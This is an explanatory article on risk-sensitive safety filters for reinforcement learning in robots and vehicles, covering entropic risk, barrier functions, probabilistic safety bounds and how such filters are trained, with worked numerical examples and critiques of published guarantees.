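# Risk-sensitive safety filters for reinforcement learning

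## What is a risk-sensitive safety filter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to control a system. Training improves whatever the designer chose to score, so an agent that has learned to drive fast may still leave the road. A safety filter guards against such failures by checking every action the agent proposes before it reaches the system. If the action passes a safety test, the filter lets it through; otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that passes. In a risk-sensitive safety filter, the test gives extra weight to rare bad outcomes, so a small chance of a serious failure can block an action that looks harmless on average. Researchers have developed such filters mainly for robots, vehicles and other physical systems, where random disturbances occur constantly and nobody knows the exact laws of motion.

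### States, actions and values

A state describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. At each time step, the agent observes the state and chooses an action, such as a braking force. The system then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines the agent's objective in the usual way, as maximising the expected return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of future rewards. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less; at γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, and a value function assigns a value to every state.

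Safety gets its own value function, with costs in place of rewards. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, a journal article of 2025, attach a cost c(x) to every state x, high in the unsafe states, and define the safety value

V(x) = E[c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …], with x₀ = x.

Here E is the expected value, and a low V means a safe state. The costs add up along the path the system takes under a backup policy, a separate policy trained only to keep the system safe. The nominal policy, which is trained for the task, does not affect V. With the simplest cost, 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one, V is a discounted count of the unsafe steps along that path. An unsafe starting state already adds 1 to the count, so every state with V below 1 must be safe. This kind of reasoning gives the outer threshold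 ξ̄, for which every state with V(x) ≤ ξ̄ is safe.

### Safe now, doomed later

The safe set is the collection of states that the designer allows. For a self-driving car, Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, take it to be the road. A safety test has to look beyond the next state, because a car can be in the safe set and already be unable to stay there. Suppose a car is heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from the edge it is still on the road but can't stop in time. A test that checked only whether the next state was in the safe set would pass every action until the last instant, when it would reject them all. Alshiekh and colleagues also use a car and a cliff to argue that a safe controller has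 to plan ahead, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats such delayed failures as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

A filter must therefore keep the system inside a smaller set of states, where some available action always keeps it in that set. Control theorists call such a set invariant. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the largest one for a model car on a race track. The set shrinks inwards from the edges of the track as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away. Wang and colleagues call this smaller set the "safe set" and the designer's set the "constraint set", while Curi and colleagues and Lederer and colleagues use "safe set" for the designer's. If the system is subject to noise with no upper limit, it will eventually leave any bounded set, so a designer can at best ask for a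 high probability of staying inside at each step.

### The filter as an optimisation

Write π*(x) for the action that the nominal policy proposes in state x. The filter solves

minimise ‖π*(x) − u‖ over the available actions u, subject to u passing the safety test.

The double bars measure the distance between two actions, such as two combinations of steering and braking. When the nominal action passes, the smallest distance is zero and the filter changes nothing. When it fails, the filter outputs the nearest action that passes. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) starts from this formulation with the constraint written as "u is safe", and the rest of the paper is about what should replace that constraint.

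"Nearest" refers only to the actions. The optimisation ignores the reward, so the filter makes the smallest correction to the controls. That may not be the correction that disrupts the task least, since even a small turn of the wheel can make a car miss its exit.

Wang and colleagues describe a filter as a monitor that tests proposed actions, a fallback (the backup policy) and a rule for intervening. The simplest rule is to switch from the nominal policy to the backup policy when the system reaches the boundary of the invariant set. This rule intervenes as rarely as possible, but if the nominal policy keeps steering back towards the boundary, control can flip rapidly between the two policies and the motion becomes erratic. Solving the optimisation at every step gives smoother corrections. This approach still depends on the backup policy, because the optimisation has a solution only if at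 least one action passes the test, and the backup policy's action is the natural candidate.

### Barrier functions

Many filters express the test through a control barrier function. This is a function h that is non-negative only on safe states and whose permitted rate of decrease keeps the system among them. In its simplest form the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −κh

for some positive constant κ. Far from danger h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so h never turns negative.

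For the car and the cliff, a suitable h is the distance to the edge minus the braking distance. Take κ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second. At 100 metres from the edge, h is 60 and the condition allows any acceleration up to 10 metres per second squared, so the filter does not change the action of a nominal policy that accelerates gently. At 50 metres, h is 10 and the condition requires braking at 2.5 metres per second squared or harder, so the filter brakes at exactly 2.5, the allowed action closest to the nominal one. At 40 metres, h is zero and only full braking is allowed. At 30 metres and the same speed, h would be −10, which correctly indicates that the car cannot stop before the edge, although it is still on the road.

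For a wide class of systems in continuous time, this condition is linear in the action, and Wang and colleagues note that the filter then becomes a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time. In discrete time, the condition is a lower bound on h at the next step, and the optimisation is generally no longer convex, which makes it harder to solve. Finding h is harder than solving the optimisation. The braking formula was available because the car moves in a straight line and its brakes are known, but Wang and colleagues point out that no universal recipe exists. An alternative is to use ordinary reinforcement learning to estimate the safety value V. If ξ is a level below the outer threshold ξ̄, then B(x) = ξ − V(x) behaves like a barrier function.

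### Process noise and model uncertainty

The braking example assumed that the filter has an accurate model of the brakes. Real systems differ from their models in two ways. Process noise is randomness in each step, such as a gust of wind, a bump in the road, or a motor that delivers slightly more torque than commanded. Model uncertainty is incomplete knowledge of the fixed rules that govern how the system moves, which depend on properties such as the grip of the tyres or the mass of a robot's body.

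The distinction matters because random disturbances and model errors accumulate differently. Independent gusts of wind partly cancel over many steps, whereas a wrong estimate of grip is wrong in the same direction at every step. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 67 metres to stop. At 50 metres from the edge, the dry-road barrier function is still 10, which counts as safe, but the car can no longer stop in time. More data can shrink model uncertainty, as Curi and colleagues observe of models learned from repeated runs, but it does not make the wind less random.

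A test that uses the average stopping distance can miss a serious risk. Suppose the road is dry with probability 80% and wet with probability 20%. The average stopping distance is about 45 metres, so a car 50 metres from the cliff passes the test with almost 5 metres to spare. But the car goes over the cliff when the road is wet, which happens one time in five.

Lederer and colleagues assume that the designer has a probability distribution over possible laws of motion. It may come from uncertainty about a few parameters, or from statistical methods such as Gaussian process regression, which fits a function to data and estimates the error of the fit. Given that distribution and a known distribution of the noise, the next state is a random variable, and so is its safety value. The designer must then choose how to judge a random safety value.

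### Measures of risk

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) defines a risk metric as a mapping from a random cost to a single number. Safety filters mostly use five such mappings.

The mean weights every outcome by its probability. Value-at-risk at the 95% level is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 95%. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 95% level is the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes. Entropic risk is

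R_β[C] = (1/β) log E[exp(βC)],

where C is the cost and the risk parameter β > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. The formula exponentiates the cost, averages, and then takes the logarithm to return to the original scale. The worst case is the highest cost that can occur at all.

These measures give clearly different values for a gamble with a cost of 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The table also includes a second gamble, with a cost of 20 with probability 0.5% and 0 otherwise.

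| Measure | Cost 10 with probability 1% | Cost 20 with probability 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 95% value-at-risk | 0 | 0 |
| 95% CVaR | 2 | 2 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 5.4 | 14.7 |
| Worst case | 10 | 20 |

Value-at-risk at the 95% level does not reflect the accident. The cost is 0 in 99% of cases, so the value-at-risk is 0, and it would still be 0 if the accident cost a million. CVaR does reflect the accident because it averages the worst 5% of outcomes. One fifth of those cost 10 and the rest cost 0, which gives a CVaR of 2. But because this is a plain average, the second gamble has the same CVaR as the first. Entropic risk differs between the two gambles. At β = 1, the exponential turns a cost of 10 into about 22,000 and a cost of 0 into 1, so the accident dominates the average despite its 1% probability. For small β, entropic risk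 is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. It tends to the mean as β tends to zero and to the worst case as β grows without limit.

How cautious a given β makes the filter depends on the scale of the cost. If the designer recorded the same accident as a cost of 0.1 instead of 10, entropic risk at β = 1 would exceed the mean by only about 5%, and a filter that had been very cautious would become nearly risk-neutral. Rescaling the cost does not change CVaR's level of caution.

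Control methods built on the worst case come with guarantees under uncertainty, but Noorani (2023) warns in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity* that they can be too conservative to use. He gives the example of everyday driving. By his rough calculation, the daily chance of sudden death in a road accident in the United States is below one in a million, and people drive anyway. A planner that considered only the worst outcome would never drive. At the other extreme, policies trained on the average tend to be brittle when conditions differ from those in training. Entropic risk and CVaR both let the designer choose a level of caution between these extremes.

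### The risk-sensitive test

Lederer and colleagues fill in the missing constraint with entropic risk. An action u passes if

R_β[V(x⁺)] ≤ ξ,

where x⁺ is the random state that follows when the system takes action u in state x, and ξ is the inner threshold, set below ξ̄ to leave a margin. The expectation inside R_β runs over both the noise and the possible laws of motion, so bad luck and a bad model enter the same calculation.

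Suppose the inner threshold is 1 and an action has a 99% chance of leading to a state with V = 0 and a 1% chance of leading to one with V = 10, as in the first gamble. A filter that used the mean would allow the action, and so would an entropic filter with β = 0.1. With β = 1, the risk is 5.4, so the filter looks for another action. This limit on risk also caps the probability that the next state lies beyond the outer threshold, which gives the filter its formal guarantee.

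The filter is risk-averse only about the next step. It applies exponential weighting to the spread of V across possible next states, but V is an ordinary expected value over the whole future under the backup policy. A disaster that might occur fifty steps later affects V only through this average, so the filter reacts to it strongly only once a single step can change V sharply.

Without randomness, the condition can also be written in terms of a barrier function B(x) = ξ − V(x), as B(x⁺) ≥ 0. The system may use up its whole margin in a single step, provided the next state is still within the inner threshold. The filter therefore does not force the car in the example to slow down gradually unless V already reflects the need to do so.

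### From shields to risk-sensitive filters

Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea of a separate safety component into reinforcement learning and called it shielding. They write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds". An algorithm then treats safety as a game against the environment and computes in advance the states from which the system can avoid every violation. The resulting shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct unsafe actions after the agent chooses them. The shield is built from a finite abstraction of the environment, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that abstraction is. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this approach. It performs a single computation before training, then compares agents trained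 behind shields with different thresholds in small grid worlds where a slippery floor borders lava.

Control engineers worked on continuous systems, where such games become unwieldy. Predictive safety filters plan a short distance ahead at every step and let the nominal action through if a safe continuation exists. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a way to allow learning-based controllers and human operators in safety-critical systems. They suit many kinds of dynamics, but the planning can take too long for fast machines. Barrier functions and reachability methods do most of the computation at the design stage instead. Reachability methods usually compute V on a grid, which limits them to systems with few state variables. Other filters rely on a known backup controller, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026)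 compares three of them by the set of states in which each stays inactive.

Curi and colleagues then turned safety into a reinforcement-learning problem by expressing the safe set through costs and learning both V and the backup policy. Their filter passes an action only if the safety value, averaged over process noise, stays below the threshold even under the worst model in a set of plausible ones. Each decision therefore contains a maximisation inside a minimisation, which takes a lot of computation. The filter also does not distinguish barely plausible models from very likely ones.

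In a 2023 conference paper, Lederer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the confidence-based filter, replaced that construction with the single entropic-risk condition. Their contribution was to combine a risk measure with learned safety conditions. Risk measures had already been used in other safety conditions. As Lederer and colleagues acknowledge, an engineer who has derived a barrier condition by hand can put CVaR into it fairly easily, and filters of that kind form a separate line of work.

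The paper presents the filter as an engineered form of response inhibition, the human ability to suppress a habitual reaction in favour of a more appropriate one, and cites psychological research linking this ability to people's attitudes to risk. Studies only partly support that link. In *How Does Response Inhibition Influence Decision Making When Gambling?*, Stevens, Brevers and colleagues (2015) found that people preferred lower bets when they occasionally had to stop a response in a second task, but not when they were told to respond as accurately as possible. *Beyond risk reduction*, a study of adolescents, found that better cognitive control was associated with lower levels of harmful risk-taking but was unrelated to positive risk-taking. The analogy explains where the idea for the filter came from, but has no bearing on whether the filter keeps a robot safe.

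The 2025 journal article by Lederer and colleagues extends the method to disturbances that have a known size limit but unknown probabilities. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) adapts the filter to groups of agents that know one another's states but must choose their actions independently. Its condition, −R_β[−h(x⁺)] ≥ αh(x) + ε, replaces the expected value in the usual barrier condition for noisy systems with entropic risk. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the current margin that must remain after the next step, and ε adds a fixed reserve.

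## How does a limit on risk bound the chance of leaving the safe set?

The filter limits the entropic risk of the next state's safety value, but a designer usually needs to know the probability that the system leaves the safe set. Lederer and colleagues connected the two with a proof of a few lines in their 2023 conference paper and repeated it almost unchanged in their 2025 journal article. They use V to define a region that contains no unsafe states, then show that limiting the risk makes the system unlikely to leave that region at the next step.

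### A region with no unsafe states

The designer picks a cost c(x) that is never negative and that is at least some positive number ĉ in every unsafe state. The safety value normally obeys Bellman's equation,

V(x) = c(x) + γE[V(x⁺)],

which splits the expected future cost into the cost of the current state and the discounted safety value of the next one. In an unsafe state the cost is at least ĉ, and the next state's safety value cannot be lower than the lowest value V takes anywhere. Every unsafe state therefore satisfies

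V(x) ≥ ĉ + γ min V,

and any state with a lower V must be safe. Curi and colleagues published this argument in 2022. They also allowed negative costs, which make the second term important: an unsafe state can then have a low V because negative costs later on cancel the present one. If costs are never negative, min V is at least zero, so any level below ĉ can serve as the outer threshold ξ̄.

The outer set contains the states with V(x) ≤ ξ̄, and the inner set contains those with V(x) ≤ ξ. Both are sub-level sets of V. The outer set lies entirely within the safe set, but a cautious choice of ξ̄ can make it needlessly small. In the journal article, Lederer and colleagues simulate a vehicle passing a round obstacle. There ĉ is 1 and V falls to zero far from the obstacle, so the formula gives a threshold of 1. But V is 48.87 at the edge of the obstacle and higher inside it, so every state with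 V below 48.87 is safe. A threshold of 1 would keep the vehicle much further away than necessary. A better method is to search numerically for the lowest V among the unsafe states and set ξ̄ just below it.

### From risk to probability

The main result assumes that, for some β > 0 and some inner threshold ξ below ξ̄,

R_β[V(x⁺)] ≤ ξ at every state x in the outer set.

Take any such state. Let I equal 1 if the next state lies outside the outer set, so that V(x⁺) > ξ̄, and 0 otherwise. The average of I is the probability of leaving the outer set. The proof replaces I with a larger quantity that is easier to average:

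I ≤ exp(β(V(x⁺) − ξ̄)).

If the next state is outside the outer set, the exponent is positive and the right-hand side is greater than 1. If the next state is inside, I is 0, and an exponential is always greater than 0. The inequality therefore holds in both cases, and averaging both sides gives

P(V(x⁺) > ξ̄) ≤ E[exp(βV(x⁺))] · exp(−βξ̄).

The definition of entropic risk can be rearranged as E[exp(βC)] = exp(βR_β[C]). The right-hand side is therefore exp(β(R_β[V(x⁺)] − ξ̄)), and since the risk is at most ξ,

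P(V(x⁺) > ξ̄) ≤ exp(β(ξ − ξ̄)) = δ.

The exponent is negative because ξ is below ξ̄, so δ is less than 1.

This is a Chernoff bound. It holds for any distribution of V(x⁺) for which the average of exp(βV(x⁺)) is finite, as it always is when the cost has an upper limit. Entropic risk suits this argument because its definition contains the same exponential as the bound.

A limit on the average of V(x⁺) gives a much weaker result. Suppose the average is 8, the lowest possible value is 0 and ξ̄ is 12. The inequality that Curi and colleagues use for a single step then only bounds the chance of leaving at 8/12, or 67%. The average alone can't give a tighter bound, because V(x⁺) could be about 12 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. To get a useful guarantee over many steps, Curi and colleagues also assume that V tends to fall from step to step. They divide the outer set into nested layers and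 bound the probability of moving from each layer to the others.

### A worked example

Suppose that, at the state from which the system is most likely to leave the outer set, V(x⁺) has a normal distribution with mean 8 and variance 1, and that ξ̄ is 12. For a normal distribution, entropic risk is exactly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so

R_β[V(x⁺)] = 8 + β/2.

The smallest ξ that satisfies the condition equals the risk, which gives the bound δ = exp(β(8 + β/2 − 12)) = exp(β²/2 − 4β).

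| β | Smallest possible ξ | δ | Certified safety over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 0.030 | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.00034 | 71% |
| 6 | 11 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 7 | 11.5 | 0.030 | below 0.1% |
| 8 | none below 12 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The best choice is β = 4, which gives δ ≈ 0.00034. The true probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by four standard deviations is about 0.00003, so the bound is roughly ten times the true value.

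The proof bounds only the chance of leaving the outer set. Both papers, however, state the result as one-step δ-safety on the inner set, which would mean that a system starting in the inner set stays there with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, the inner threshold at β = 4 is 10, and V(x⁺) exceeds it about 2.3% of the time, far more often than the 0.034% that δ would allow. Replacing ξ̄ with ξ in the proof gives a bound of exp(0) = 1, which doesn't limit the chance of leaving the inner set.

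The system will sometimes be between the two thresholds, and the guarantee continues from there only if the condition holds throughout the outer set. The guarantee ends beyond the outer threshold, but the system may still be in the safe set, because the outer set usually leaves out some safe states. The chance of an accident at the next step can therefore be lower than the chance of leaving the outer set.

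### Why β and ξ have to be chosen together

A larger β and a lower ξ both reduce δ = exp(β(ξ − ξ̄)), but they can't be chosen independently, because the policy's risk rises with β. In the example, β = 6 and ξ = 9 would give a δ of about 0.00000002, but the risk at β = 6 is 11, so the policy does not satisfy the condition with ξ = 9 and the formula doesn't apply. Raising β tightens the bound only if the rise in risk doesn't narrow the gap between ξ and ξ̄ too much. In the example, raising β beyond 4 no longer tightens the bound.

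Lederer and colleagues make the same point and recommend searching for the pair that gives the smallest δ while still satisfying the condition. The right pair depends on the size of the uncertainty. If the standard deviation in the example is 2 instead of 1, the risk becomes 8 + 2β. The best β is then 1, with δ ≈ 0.14, and a β of 2 or more gives no guarantee. So β = 4, which worked well on the less noisy system, no longer satisfies the condition. A noisier system has a higher risk at the same β, because β multiplies the uncertainty. More uncertainty therefore calls for a smaller β.

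### Neurotic breakdown

At β = 8, the risk in the example reaches 12, and no inner threshold below ξ̄ can satisfy the condition. If this happens for every action in some state, the filter has no action to output. Lederer and colleagues describe such a controller as "too phobic to act" and compare its failure to neurotic breakdown, a known problem in risk-sensitive control.

*Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses the term for a planning problem whose optimal cost is finite at one risk parameter and infinite at a larger one. This can happen even if every step has a finite cost, because the average of an exponential can diverge. The filter can break down before the average diverges. In the example, the risk at β = 8 is finite but too high.

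Part of the explanation is that a very risk-averse controller plans as if against an opponent. Fleming (2006), in *Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control and Differential Games*, describes how, in the limit of total risk sensitivity, the equation for the best controller becomes that of a zero-sum game in which the other player chooses the most damaging disturbances. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) reports simulations of a standard controller with exponential costs as it approaches this limit. As the risk parameter rose, the controller regulated the state more strictly but used more control effort, and close to breakdown it became very conservative. The paper's alternative controller, which handles risk differently, remained well behaved at every setting of its own parameter.

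Whether a critical value of β exists depends on the noise, although Lederer and colleagues write in their remark on breakdown that one does. Entropic risk never exceeds the worst possible outcome. If some action keeps V(x⁺) below ξ̄ even in the worst case, it satisfies the condition for every β, and δ falls towards zero as β grows. A normal distribution has no worst case, so in the example breakdown must occur at some finite β.

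### The condition as a barrier

The barrier form B(x⁺) ≥ 0, with B(x) = ξ − V(x), applies only without randomness. For the full condition, reversing the signs and adding V(x) to both sides gives

V(x) − R_β[V(x⁺)] ≥ V(x) − ξ.

The left-hand side is a risk-averse version of the change B(x⁺) − B(x), and the right-hand side is −B(x), so the condition is a discrete, risk-averse counterpart of dh/dt ≥ −κh.

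Between the two thresholds, B is negative, and the condition requires the next state to be back in the inner set after the allowance for risk. If ξ = 10 and the current state has V = 11.5, for example, the action's next-state risk must be at most 10. Lederer and colleagues describe this as a requirement that the dynamics contract towards the inner set. A heavy machine under a fast controller moves very little in one step, so there may be no action that meets the condition. The designer then has to move ξ closer to ξ̄, which raises δ.

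The multi-agent paper by Lederer and colleagues works with a single threshold, which has the role of ξ̄, and its barrier function is h(x) = ξ̄ − V(x). Rearranged, its condition is

R_β[V(x⁺)] ≤ ξ̄ − ε − αh(x).

If α is 0, this is the original condition with ξ = ξ̄ − ε, so the fixed reserve ε is the gap between the two thresholds. If α is positive, the limit is stricter for states deeper inside the set, and the system has to approach the edge gradually.

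### Proving that a policy fails

A policy that does not satisfy the condition may still be safe, because the bound is loose. In the journal article, Lederer and colleagues therefore added a converse test that can show that a policy fails. It uses entropic risk with a negative β, which gives extra weight to good outcomes, so the result lies below the mean. Suppose that, at some state in the outer set, even this optimistic estimate is above the outer threshold:

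R_β[V(x⁺)] ≥ ξ for some β < 0 and some ξ > ξ̄.

The same kind of exponential bound, now applied to the event that the system stays, gives

P(V(x⁺) ≤ ξ̄) ≤ exp(β(ξ − ξ̄)).

Since β is negative, the right-hand side is less than 1. For example, if V(x⁺) has mean 16 and variance 1, the estimate at β = −4 is 14, and the chance of staying in the outer set is at most 0.034%. One such state rules out δ-safety on the outer set for small δ, whereas the original condition has to hold at every state.

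Many policies pass neither test. Suppose the designer tolerates a 1% chance of leaving the safe set, ξ̄ is 12, and V(x⁺) at the worst state is normally distributed with variance 1. Even with the best β in each test, the result depends on the mean as follows.

| Mean of V(x⁺) | True chance of leaving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.003% | proved safe enough |
| 9.3 | 0.35% | undecided |
| 11 | 16% | undecided |
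| 12 | 50% | undecided |
| 13 | 84% | proved not safe enough |

The undecided range runs from a mean of about 9.0 to about 12.1, and the true dividing line is at 9.7, so policies in most of the range exceed the 1% limit. The converse test detects gross failures but is little help in distinguishing a 1% risk from a 10% risk. Lederer and colleagues attribute the undecided cases mainly to the approximations in the two bounds, and partly to the choice of cost, which affects how well the outer set matches the safe set.

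A policy that fails the converse test fails it for only one outer set. Under that policy, the system may leave the set but remain in safe states, and a different cost could produce a set that the policy does keep the system in.

### From one step to many

A robot that takes 50 control steps per second completes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds, so a guarantee for one step is of limited use by itself. Both single-agent papers extend it by multiplication. If the system stays in the outer set with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, whatever happened before, it stays there for K steps with probability at least

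(1 − δ)^K.

In the example, with β = 4, this gives a probability of about 71% of staying in the safe set over 1,000 steps. The true probability of leaving, 0.00003 per step, would give about 97%, so the tenfold looseness of the one-step bound has a large effect over a long run. Certifying 99% over 1,000 steps requires a δ of about 0.00001, which puts the mean of V(x⁺) 4.8 standard deviations from ξ̄ instead of 4. The increase is fairly small because δ falls exponentially with the square of the distance.

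For any positive δ, the K-step bound tends to zero as K grows. The journal article therefore claims only one-step δ-safety for systems with unbounded noise and reserves the term "δ-safe" for a guarantee over unlimited time. The 2023 paper, however, uses "δ-safe" for the one-step property.

The K-step bound also depends on the length of a step. Suppose the state with mean 8 and variance 1 lies at the edge of the outer set, so that V falls by 4 on average in one step. If the controller runs four times as fast, and the fall and the variance are spread evenly over the four shorter steps, V falls from the edge by 1 per step on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best δ for one short step is exp(−2), about 14%, and the certified safety over the same period as before drops from 99.97% to 56%. It drops even though the motion is the same, because the bound is calculated as if the system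 were back at the edge of the outer set at the start of every step. A real system would usually have moved inwards by then.

In the multi-agent paper, Lederer and colleagues use the starting state to improve the bound for the first step. Their certified probability of staying safe for K steps is

(1 − exp(−β(αh(x₀) + ε))) · (1 − exp(−βε))^(K−1).

For the later steps, only the reserve ε contributes, because the calculation assumes only that the system is somewhere in the set. The simulations in that paper use ε = 0, so the second factor is zero for any K above 1 and the formula gives no guarantee beyond the first step. The guarantee for the first step is also weak. In the simulation of two agents that pull a mass by springs, β is 1, α is 0.1 and the threshold is 5, so αh(x₀) is at most 0.5 and the certified probability is at most 39%. The theorem does not explain why the filtered agents respected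 their position limits with high probability in the simulation.

### When the same unknown model persists

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if the randomness is drawn independently at every step. This is often true of process noise but usually not of model uncertainty. The test averages over the possible laws of motion as if a new one were drawn at each step, but a real robot's mass, for example, stays the same throughout a run.

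A small example shows how badly the K-step bound can fail. Suppose there are 100 equally likely models, numbered 1 to 100, and no process noise. Under model j, the system moves from the start to state j, and from state j it leaves the safe set. From any other numbered state, model j moves the system to a safe state, where it stays.

Every model leads from the start to a safe state, and the system reaches state 37 only if model 37 is the true one. Model 37 then takes it out of the safe set. The same is true of every other numbered state and its model, so the second step always fails. Yet only one model leads out of the safe set from each numbered state, so the estimated one-step chance of failure is at most 1% everywhere, and the K-step bound gives about 98% safety over two steps. Even the cruder estimate, adding up the one-step risks, is wrong because it gives only a 2% chance of failure.

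The entropic condition does not prevent this. Suppose the unsafe state costs 1, the system then goes to the resting place at no further cost, and γ is 0.9. The start has V = 0.81, since the failure is certain and two steps away. Each numbered state has V = 0.009, and the unsafe state has V = 1. With ξ̄ just below 1, ξ = 0.81 and β = 24, the start lies in the inner set, the condition holds at every state in the outer set, and δ is about 1%.

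In this example, V reflects the danger because its definition follows each model over the whole run. The test fails to detect the danger because it uses only the next state's V, which averages over all 100 models again. For the same reason, Bellman's equation fails at the start, where it would give a V of 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.0081 instead of 0.81. The formula ĉ + γ min V relies on that equation, so the simpler rule of choosing ξ̄ below ĉ is safer when the unknown model is persistent.

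The 100 models are artificial, but the pattern is common. A car with weak brakes ends up closer to the cliff than planned, and that position is dangerous because the brakes are weak. A filter that uses the original odds of weak brakes underestimates the danger. The published simulations have this kind of uncertainty too. Lederer and colleagues vary the body mass of a simulated running robot in the single-agent papers, and in the multi-agent paper they draw one unknown parameter at the start of each run.

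Persistence can also make the K-step bound too pessimistic. If one model in 100 is dangerous in every state and the other 99 are harmless everywhere, the system has a 99% chance of staying safe for any number of steps. With δ = 1%, however, (1 − δ)^K gives about 0.004% for 1,000 steps. The one-step figure alone is not enough to distinguish this case from the earlier one, because it leaves out how the true model affects which states the system reaches.

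Updating the probabilities of the models after every step would correct them, but perhaps too late for the filter to act on them. On reaching state 37, the filter would assign probability 1 to model 37 and the test would correctly fail, but no safe action would be left.

Curi and colleagues avoid the problem by treating model error separately. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ_f, the true model lies within known error limits at all states and actions at once. Their filter guards against every model within those limits. The chance that the true model lies outside them counts once for the entire run, so the total chance of failure is δ_n + δ_f − δ_nδ_f, where δ_n is the K-step bound for the noise. In the example with 100 models, such a filter would have to guard against at least 99 of them and would reject the first move. The journal article's guarantee for disturbances of limited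 size also covers all states at once, so it does not depend on multiplying one-step probabilities.

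## How is the filter learned and run?

Almost all the learning for a risk-sensitive filter happens in simulation, before the agent controls the real system. In their 2023 conference paper, Lederer and colleagues present the procedure as an algorithm called "Safe RL using Risk-Sensitive Filters". It trains the nominal policy and the backup policy separately, and uses them together only when the filter runs on the real system.

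### The algorithm

The designer starts with the probability distribution over possible laws of motion. This distribution can come from parameter uncertainty, Gaussian process regression, or an ensemble, which is a group of neural networks trained on the same data. Disagreement among the networks indicates how uncertain a prediction is. The algorithm then has three stages.

1. Draw a model from the distribution, run the nominal policy on it for one roll-out (a simulated run), and use the data to increase the policy's expected reward. Repeat until the policy stops improving.
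2. Train the backup policy in the same way, but to minimise V.
3. Run the nominal policy on the real system and solve the filter problem at every step.

Any standard training method works for the first two stages. Lederer and colleagues recommend methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a value function together with the policy, so the designer doesn't have to fit V afterwards. But SAC's value function also includes a bonus for random behaviour, so it equals V only if the designer removes the bonus.

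The designer also has to set the thresholds and β before the third stage, but only once the backup policy is ready, because V depends on that policy.

The 2023 paper describes the requirement for a distribution over models as unrestrictive in practice. Such a distribution is easy to obtain, but the guarantee holds only if the real system behaves like a draw from it. The models in an ensemble trained on slow driving may make nearly the same predictions about fast driving and still be wrong.

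### Choosing the safety cost

The simplest safety cost is the indicator, which is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Curi and colleagues point out that, without noise, the outer set can match the safe set exactly with this cost. But the indicator doesn't measure how close a safe state is to an unsafe one. A car ten centimetres from the edge of the road has the same cost as a car in the middle, so the backup policy has to leave the road many times in simulation before it learns to avoid the edge.

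A graded cost rises as the system approaches danger. For a vehicle passing a round obstacle of radius 1, Lederer and colleagues use a cost of max(0, 2 − d), where d is the distance from the obstacle's centre. The cost starts to rise one unit away from the obstacle and reaches ĉ = 1 at its edge. In the multi-agent paper, Lederer and colleagues use smooth versions of the indicator.

Graded costs can shrink the outer set, because safe states now have costs too. Suppose ĉ is 1 and the backup policy needs three steps to leave a safe region where each step has a cost of 0.5. At γ = 0.99, V is about 1.5 at the start, so the simple threshold of 1 excludes the starting state, even though no accident would follow from it.

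The indicator also has a more basic problem, which follows from Bellman's equation. Under the backup policy, the average next value is

E[V(x⁺)] = (V(x) − c(x)) / γ,

so V falls on average only where c(x) is greater than (1 − γ)V(x). With the indicator, c is 0 in every safe state, and V rises on average wherever it is positive. If γ is 0.99 and the inner threshold is 10, a safe state with V = 9.95 has an average next value of 10.05. Entropic risk is never below the average, so the backup action fails the test. Every other action fails too, because the best backup policy already makes the average next value as low as possible.

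The indicator is "theoretically valid", as the journal article calls it, for finding a region without unsafe states, but it generally can't keep a noisy system inside that region. It keeps a system there only if no state has a V in the problematic range, for example when the system has no noise and the backup policy can prevent an accident from every safe state. A graded cost works in more cases, provided it is high enough near the edge of the outer set.

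### Setting the outer threshold

Lederer and colleagues regard the numerical search for the outer threshold ξ̄ as routine, but it is harder when V is a neural network with many inputs. The search may miss the unsafe state with the lowest V, or the network may underestimate V there, and either error can put unsafe states into the outer set. The backup policy therefore needs plenty of simulated experience in unsafe states, even though the filter is meant to keep the real system out of them.

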